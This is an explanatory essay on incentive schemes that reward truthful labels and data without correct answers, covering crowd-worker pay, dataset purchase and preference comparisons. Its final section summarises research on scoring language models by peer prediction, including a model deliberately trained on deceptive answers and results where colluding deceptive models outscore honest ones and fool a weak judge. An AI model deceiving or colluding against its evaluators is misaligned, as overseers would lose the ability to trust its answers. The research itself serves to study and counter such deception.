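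Careless workers are expensive whether or not they use a language model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well models and people work out whether "they" means one person or several, discarded the answers of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. That raised the price of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. The same number of labels from local students cost $69. The students were also more accurate in a small pilot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

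Models need checking too, especially when a platform has its own definition of abuse. Researchers at Caltech warn that models learn a notion of toxicity from their training data, which may not match the definition in the instructions. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found too little agreement to trust either people or models as a source of training labels, and recommends testing models on each new task. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people first label a small random sample, then concentrate on the texts where several models disagree.

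### When the label is an opinion

When a developer wants to know which response people prefer, a chatbot's choice can't replace theirs, even if it is sensible. Suppose workers who read carefully would split 80 to 20 between two responses, and a chatbot always picks the more popular one. If 30 percent of workers copy the chatbot, the vote becomes 86 to 14. If everyone copies it, the minority preference disappears from the data, and the developer trains her model on the chatbot's choices while believing they are people's preferences.

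Xu and Malkin found signs of such distortion. Participants flagged for using AI answered six of nine multiple-choice questions about drones differently from other participants. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. A third of them failed a reading question that leading chatbots answered correctly, so some may have clicked at random. In response to an open-ended question about how drone operators should treat their data, 11 percent of flagged participants said they wanted it deleted, compared with 30 percent of the others.

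Models can help find the questions that divide people. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, models disagreed with each other far more on texts that had split the three students. But a researcher who knows that a text is contentious still doesn't know how many people take each side. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models can match people's usual label for an emotion without matching how uncertain people are about it. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) therefore combines model labels with labels from people chosen to represent different viewpoints.

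Having people review a chatbot's suggestions may not save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report an experiment with 350 annotators in which such suggestions didn't make crowd workers faster at subjective tasks.

The developer therefore still has to pay people to read, and conditioning on a chatbot's answers only partly solves that problem. If every pair of responses divides opinion 80 to 20 and the chatbot always picks the favorite, careful workers score zero, the same as copiers, because one worker's choice reveals nothing about another's once the chatbot's answer is known. If half of the pairs divide opinion 95 to 5 and the rest 55 to 45, careful workers score 0.08, because they agree more often on the lopsided pairs. They earn money only to the extent that their answers show which choices are close.

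## How can a buyer set prices and value data without a test set?

A requester who uses the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule must still decide how much to pay per point. The right amount depends on how much effort workers need to examine a task and how accurate that effort makes them, and a real requester knows neither. She can't find the best price by trying several, because she can't see how accurate the labels are at any of them.

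### Finding a price from match rates

Liu and Chen estimate accuracy from how often workers' labels match. In their model, some posts take more effort to look at than others, and a worker looks only when the bonus is worth the effort. A higher bonus therefore leads her to look at more posts, which makes her labels more accurate and more likely to match another worker's. The requester can then convert the match rate m into accuracy p with Liu and Chen's earlier formula, p = ½ + ½√(2m − 1).

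Suppose that looking at an easy post costs 2 cents on average but varies widely, and that workers toss a coin on the posts they skip. The requester tries three prices and combines three labels per post by majority vote:

| Price per point | Posts workers look at | Match rate | Inferred accuracy | Majority is right | Bonuses per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 50% | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 1.5 cents |
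| 20 cents | 75% | 68% | 80% | 89.6% | 6.9 cents |
| 30 cents | 100% | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 18.4 cents |

She never sees the second column, but she can calculate the rest from the match rates if she knows the share of abusive posts. If a correct label is worth $1 to her, 20 cents is the best of the three prices. It leaves her 82.7 cents a post after bonuses, compared with 76.9 cents at the lowest price and 78.8 cents at the highest.

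The formula assumes workers make mistakes independently. If they all copy the same chatbot, their labels always match and the inferred accuracy is 100 percent, even if the chatbot is right on only 80 percent of posts. Workers who always answer "acceptable" also appear perfect. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays these workers nothing, but Liu and Chen's estimate of accuracy uses the raw match rate, without subtracting chance agreement. If workers behaved this way at every price, the requester would conclude that the lowest price buys perfect labels.

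Small errors in the observed match rate also matter more when workers' accuracy is close to chance. If the true match rate is 50 percent and the requester observes 52 percent, she infers an accuracy of 60 percent instead of 50. On easy posts, the same 2-point overestimate raises the inferred accuracy by only about 1 point.

### Keeping workers from pushing up the price

Workers who know that the requester is learning from their labels have a reason to mislead her. If they stop examining the items when the price is low, she may conclude that good labels require a higher price.

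Liu and Chen prevent this by randomly splitting the workers into two groups. The requester sets each group's price using only the other group's labels, and scores each worker against another worker in the same group. She also decides in advance how often to test each price. A worker who slacks off can therefore change the other group's future price but not her own, and she loses part of her current bonus. Liu and Chen also consider an agreement among all workers to hold out for a higher price. It is not an equilibrium, because a worker who finds a post easy to judge earns more by breaking it.

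They use regret to measure the total amount the requester loses compared with offering the best price from the beginning. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. To get this bound, the requester divides the range of prices into about T^(1/4) levels and tests each about T^(1/2) times. With 10,000 rounds, she tests 10 prices roughly 100 times each. The average loss per round falls only as T^(−1/4), so she needs 16 times as many rounds to halve it.

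The guarantee assumes that workers are equally accurate when they look and that they settle on the equilibrium that pays them most, rather than one in which nobody looks.

In *Online Crowd Learning with Heterogeneous Workers via Majority Voting*, Huang, Yu and colleagues let workers differ in accuracy but ask them to report how accurate they are. Workers then have a reason to understate their accuracy, because the platform would offer a larger reward to those who seem less likely to match the majority. Huang and colleagues use randomized rewards to make honesty the better choice. Liu and Chen's method needs only the labels, so workers have one less report they could falsify.

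### Paying for the truth when something looks wrong

Dong and colleagues replace the fixed schedule of price tests with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which payments work best. The program estimates each worker's accuracy from the labels, much as the Dawid–Skene method does, and sets each worker's payment separately. It can also consult an oracle, such as a trusted expert, who reveals how well the workers did. Consulting the oracle costs a fixed percentage on top of the normal payments.

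The program queries the oracle when it offers the lowest possible payment to more than a set share of workers, which Dong and colleagues treat as a sign of uncertainty about what to pay. During training, it also revisits rounds in which the estimated accuracies changed suddenly, because such changes can occur when workers start colluding.

Dong and colleagues tested the program on four sets of real labels, simulating the workers' decisions about effort and collusion. On a set of movie reviews, the program did about as well when it consulted the oracle occasionally as when it did so in every round. When workers didn't collude, the program did better than an earlier reinforcement-learning method, even without the oracle.

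These results depend heavily on the simulation. The simulated workers stop colluding only when everyone receives the lowest payment, whereas real workers might quit. The program worked well when workers colluded once every 150 rounds, but less well when collusion was more frequent. The oracle was also cheap, at 5 to 40 percent above the normal payment. In the moderation task, a trusted answer to a 5-cent question would cost at most 7 cents. Unlike Liu and Chen, Dong and colleagues give no bound on regret, but their method can detect a collective shortcut that would look like accuracy if judged by match rates.

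### Buying whole datasets

Requesters also buy existing data, such as patient records from several hospitals. A seller can leave out records, copy them to make the dataset look larger, or invent them. A buyer can train a model on each dataset and measure its performance on a test set, but Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, show that these scores can favor datasets altered to resemble the test set, even when the changes remove useful information. They propose measuring how much a dataset reveals about the test data instead, which still requires a test set.

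*Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) replaces the test set by comparing each seller's dataset with everyone else's. Suppose the moderation company wants to know whether a new queue is ordinary, with 20 percent abusive posts, or contains complaints, with 80 percent abusive posts. It considers both equally likely. Contractors A and B each have three correctly labeled posts drawn at random from the queue. Only one of A's posts is abusive, which raises the chance that the queue is ordinary from 50 to 80 percent.

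The company scores A by the logarithm of

Σ P(θ | A's data) × P(θ | B's data) / P(θ)

where θ is the unknown fact, here the type of queue, and the sum covers its possible values. If one of B's posts is abusive too, the sum is 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2/0.5, or 1.36, and the score is 0.31. If two of B's posts are abusive, the datasets point in different directions and the score is −0.45.

A doesn't know what B has, but she can expect the following average scores if B is honest:

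| What A submits | Average score |
|---|---|
| Her three posts | 0.13 |
| Her three posts, each included twice | 0.07 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Her three posts with the labels swapped | −0.41 |

Copying the posts makes an ordinary queue appear 94 percent likely from A's data, instead of 80 percent. She gains a little when B's data agree and loses much more when they don't. The score's average over all the datasets honest sellers might have equals the mutual information between the sellers' datasets, so by the data-processing inequality, altering a dataset can't raise that average.

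### What the guarantee covers

Chen, Shen and Zheng prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the datasets are related only through θ. This condition would fail if the contractors had labeled their posts with the same chatbot, because their datasets would share its mistakes. The buyer has to include such connections in θ or remove the parts of the data that cause them. She also has to agree with the sellers on a statistical model and verify their identities so that nobody can sell two datasets under different names.

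Honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in some models any dataset that would lead the buyer to the wrong beliefs about θ also earns strictly less on average than honest data. With two types of queue, a single post from another seller is enough to guarantee this. When the buyer wants to estimate the mean of normally distributed measurements with a known spread, the payment discourages sellers from copying or withholding data, but not necessarily from changing the values.

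Scores can be negative, so the buyer rescales them to keep every payment between zero and a fixed maximum. This narrows the pay gap between honest and invented data. If contractors can submit up to six posts each and earn up to $100, A earns about $93 on average for her honest data. Someone who has never seen the queue and invents one abusive post and two acceptable ones earns about $89. Chen, Shen and Zheng warn that people with no data can make money this way, especially if they can open several accounts.

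A buyer who purchases data every day can delay each payment by a day. This lets her compare a seller's data with what the other sellers submitted that day and with what they submitted the next day, when θ has changed. The method is similar to comparing labels for the same post with labels for different posts, and it keeps payments within fixed limits whatever the distribution of the data.

### Rewarding better data

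Honesty can be a seller's best choice even if she earns no more than someone with worse data. With two sellers, the log score is the same for both, so a seller with three posts earns as much as one with 3,000. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider this unfair and propose another way to divide the money.

The buyer randomly sets aside part of each seller's data as a small test set. For each test set, she calculates how much a seller's remaining data improve predictions when added to every possible combination of the other sellers' data, and takes a weighted average of the improvements. She then adds up the seller's averages on all the test sets except the one from the seller's own data. If the buyer included that one, a seller could raise her pay by making the two parts of her dataset predict each other.

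Sim and colleagues tested this with three sellers, using data on heart disease, power plants and a simulated task. A seller earned more by submitting honest data than by withholding half of it, adding errors, duplicating it or inserting mislabeled examples. But when one seller inserted mislabeled examples, the two honest sellers also earned less, because some of the bad data ended up in a test set used to judge them. The guarantee covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities for their parameters, but not ordinary neural networks.

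Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, also reward sellers for providing more genuine data. For data that consist of single numbers, their method works as follows:

1. Choose one value at random from the other sellers' data.
2. Calculate what share of their remaining values are no larger than it.
3. Use the seller's data to make the best possible prediction of that share.
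4. Penalize the seller by the square of the prediction error.

The buyer makes the prediction for the seller, so the seller does best by giving her the real data. Additional real data make the prediction more accurate and reduce the average penalty. For images and text, the buyer applies the same steps to numerical features of each item.

The exact guarantee requires a prior over the possible distributions of the data, which is hard to specify for images or text. A simpler version needs no prior, but it makes honesty only an approximate equilibrium. The approximation improves as sellers submit more data. In tests by Clinton and colleagues, sellers who padded real datasets with output from image generators or language models received larger penalties than honest sellers. As with labels, the comparison works only if the other sellers' data are genuine.

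### When each item is a comparison

Preference labels cause a different problem because the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule assumes that items look alike until workers judge them and that one item's label reveals nothing about another's. A worker who prefers response A to B and B to C probably also prefers A to C. Labels for different pairs are therefore related, so the requester can't use them to measure chance agreement.

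Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this relationship in *Carrot and Stick*. One worker compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. If the first worker prefers A, then A is probably a strong response and B a weak one, so C is likely to beat B and lose to A. The requester records whether each worker chose the first response in her pair. The worker who compared A with B gains 2 points if her answer matches only the second worker's, loses 2 if it matches only the third's, and otherwise gets nothing.

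Suppose all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely and every worker sees the true ranking. Among the rankings where A beats B, C beats B in two-thirds and beats A in one-third. An honest worker earns an average of 0.67 points, and someone who reports the opposite loses as much. If workers judge each pair correctly only 80 percent of the time, an honest worker's average falls to 0.24. If they all choose at random, or all choose the first response, the average is zero.

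The theory requires strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority preferring A to C is larger than either of those majorities. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. When it holds, workers earn more by all answering honestly than in any other equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy, except that they earn the same if they all reverse every answer. The requester may have to buy extra comparisons to complete the groups of three, up to six times as many as she originally wanted.

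To test the payment, Chen, Feng and Yu applied it to existing rankings of 10 kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75 percent of these people would have earned a positive average payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But the researchers had chosen people of similar age, sex and background to limit violations of their assumptions, and nobody received the payments.

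The payment may fail when people's tastes are polarized. In the paper's example, a customer who wants the newest phone technology may earn more by misreporting her preference if the requester compares her answers with those of two people who want a cheap, reliable phone. The theory also leaves out effort. If workers always choose the longer response, their answers follow a consistent ranking, so under the assumptions of the example they earn 0.67 points, while careful workers who are right 80 percent of the time earn 0.24.

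### Scoring language models by each other's answers

Developers who evaluate language models can also lack correct answers, especially if a model knows more than the people or software judging it. They often use another language model as the judge, but a capable model may fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction instead.

Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The model that provided the second answer scores

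log P(target answer | its own answer) − log P(target answer)

A model's score measures how much its answer helped the expert predict the target answer. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is correct. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and the expert share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. With different priors, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts.

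The method was tested on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. A model with 8 billion parameters was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, using an expert with only 135 million parameters and no correct answers, then restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

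A larger expert isn't necessarily better. The table shows how strongly the scores for individual answers correlated with whether the answers were correct:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can often predict the target answer on its own, so another model's answer adds little. A weak expert relies more on what it reads, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. The researchers suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers to choose one, so a developer still needs some ground truth.

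Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer therefore can't assume that an expert chosen on mathematics questions will work in other subjects. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments don't show how the method performs on current ones.

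The theorems cover a single model that deviates while the others remain honest. In one experiment with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored lower than honest ones when only one was deceptive, but higher when at least two were. With a much smaller expert, honest models generally still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed with three.
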